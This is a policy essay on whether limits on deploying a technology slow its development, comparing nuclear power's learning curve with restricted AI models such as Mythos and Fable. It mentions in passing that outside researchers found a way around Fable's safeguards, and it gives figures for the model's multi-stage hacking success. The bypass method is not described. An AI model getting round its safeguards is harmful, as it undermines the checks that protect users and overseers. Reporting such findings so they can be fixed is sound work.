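AI Impacts found that limits on the use of a technology can slow its development. This comparison has so far left out that effect by treating a model's capability as fixed before anyone decides how to deploy it. Nuclear power plants, for example, at first became cheaper as companies built more of them. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition led companies to build fewer plants and try fewer designs, so they learned more slowly how to build plants cheaply and safely. High costs then discouraged further construction.

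Suppose the cost of a technology falls by 20 percent each time total production doubles. After ten doublings, it is about 11 percent of the original cost. If restrictions stop production after three doublings, the cost stays at about 51 percent of the original, and fewer people will want to invest in the technology.

AI Impacts is very uncertain whether this applies to dangerous AI, because developers may be able to make a lot of progress with little deployment. Anthropic's experience suggests they can. It has never offered the general public the full hacking skill of its Mythos models, yet that skill kept improving. The success rate on multi-stage attack scenarios rose from 61.7 percent with Mythos 5.1 to 76.3 percent with Mythos 5.2.

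The restriction probably had little effect on development because it covered only a few uses of the model. Anthropic could still sell the model as Fable for everything else, and in June, more than 95 percent of Fable sessions never triggered the safeguards. Nuclear regulators, by contrast, restricted the whole product. A law that kept new general models off the market would cut the revenue that pays for the next ones, but it would also block their ordinary uses. Companies could still use the models internally to speed up their own research.

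Restrictions may do more to slow a developer's rivals. Fable's classifiers also screen for attempts at distillation. If they catch those attempts, rivals will have to do more of the work themselves.

But limiting deployment can also slow progress on safety. Within days of Fable's release, Amazon's researchers reported a way around its safeguards, and Anthropic used the report to improve them. Outsiders have fewer chances to find such weaknesses in a model that few people can use.

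Limits on use could do more to slow the development of politically persuasive AI. Hackenburg's team had to pay thousands of people to talk to its models, but a campaign that used a persuasive chatbot on real voters could collect similar data from those conversations. A ban on such campaigns would remove that source of training data and some of the customers who would pay for a better model. It wouldn't remove the persuasive skill that general models already have.
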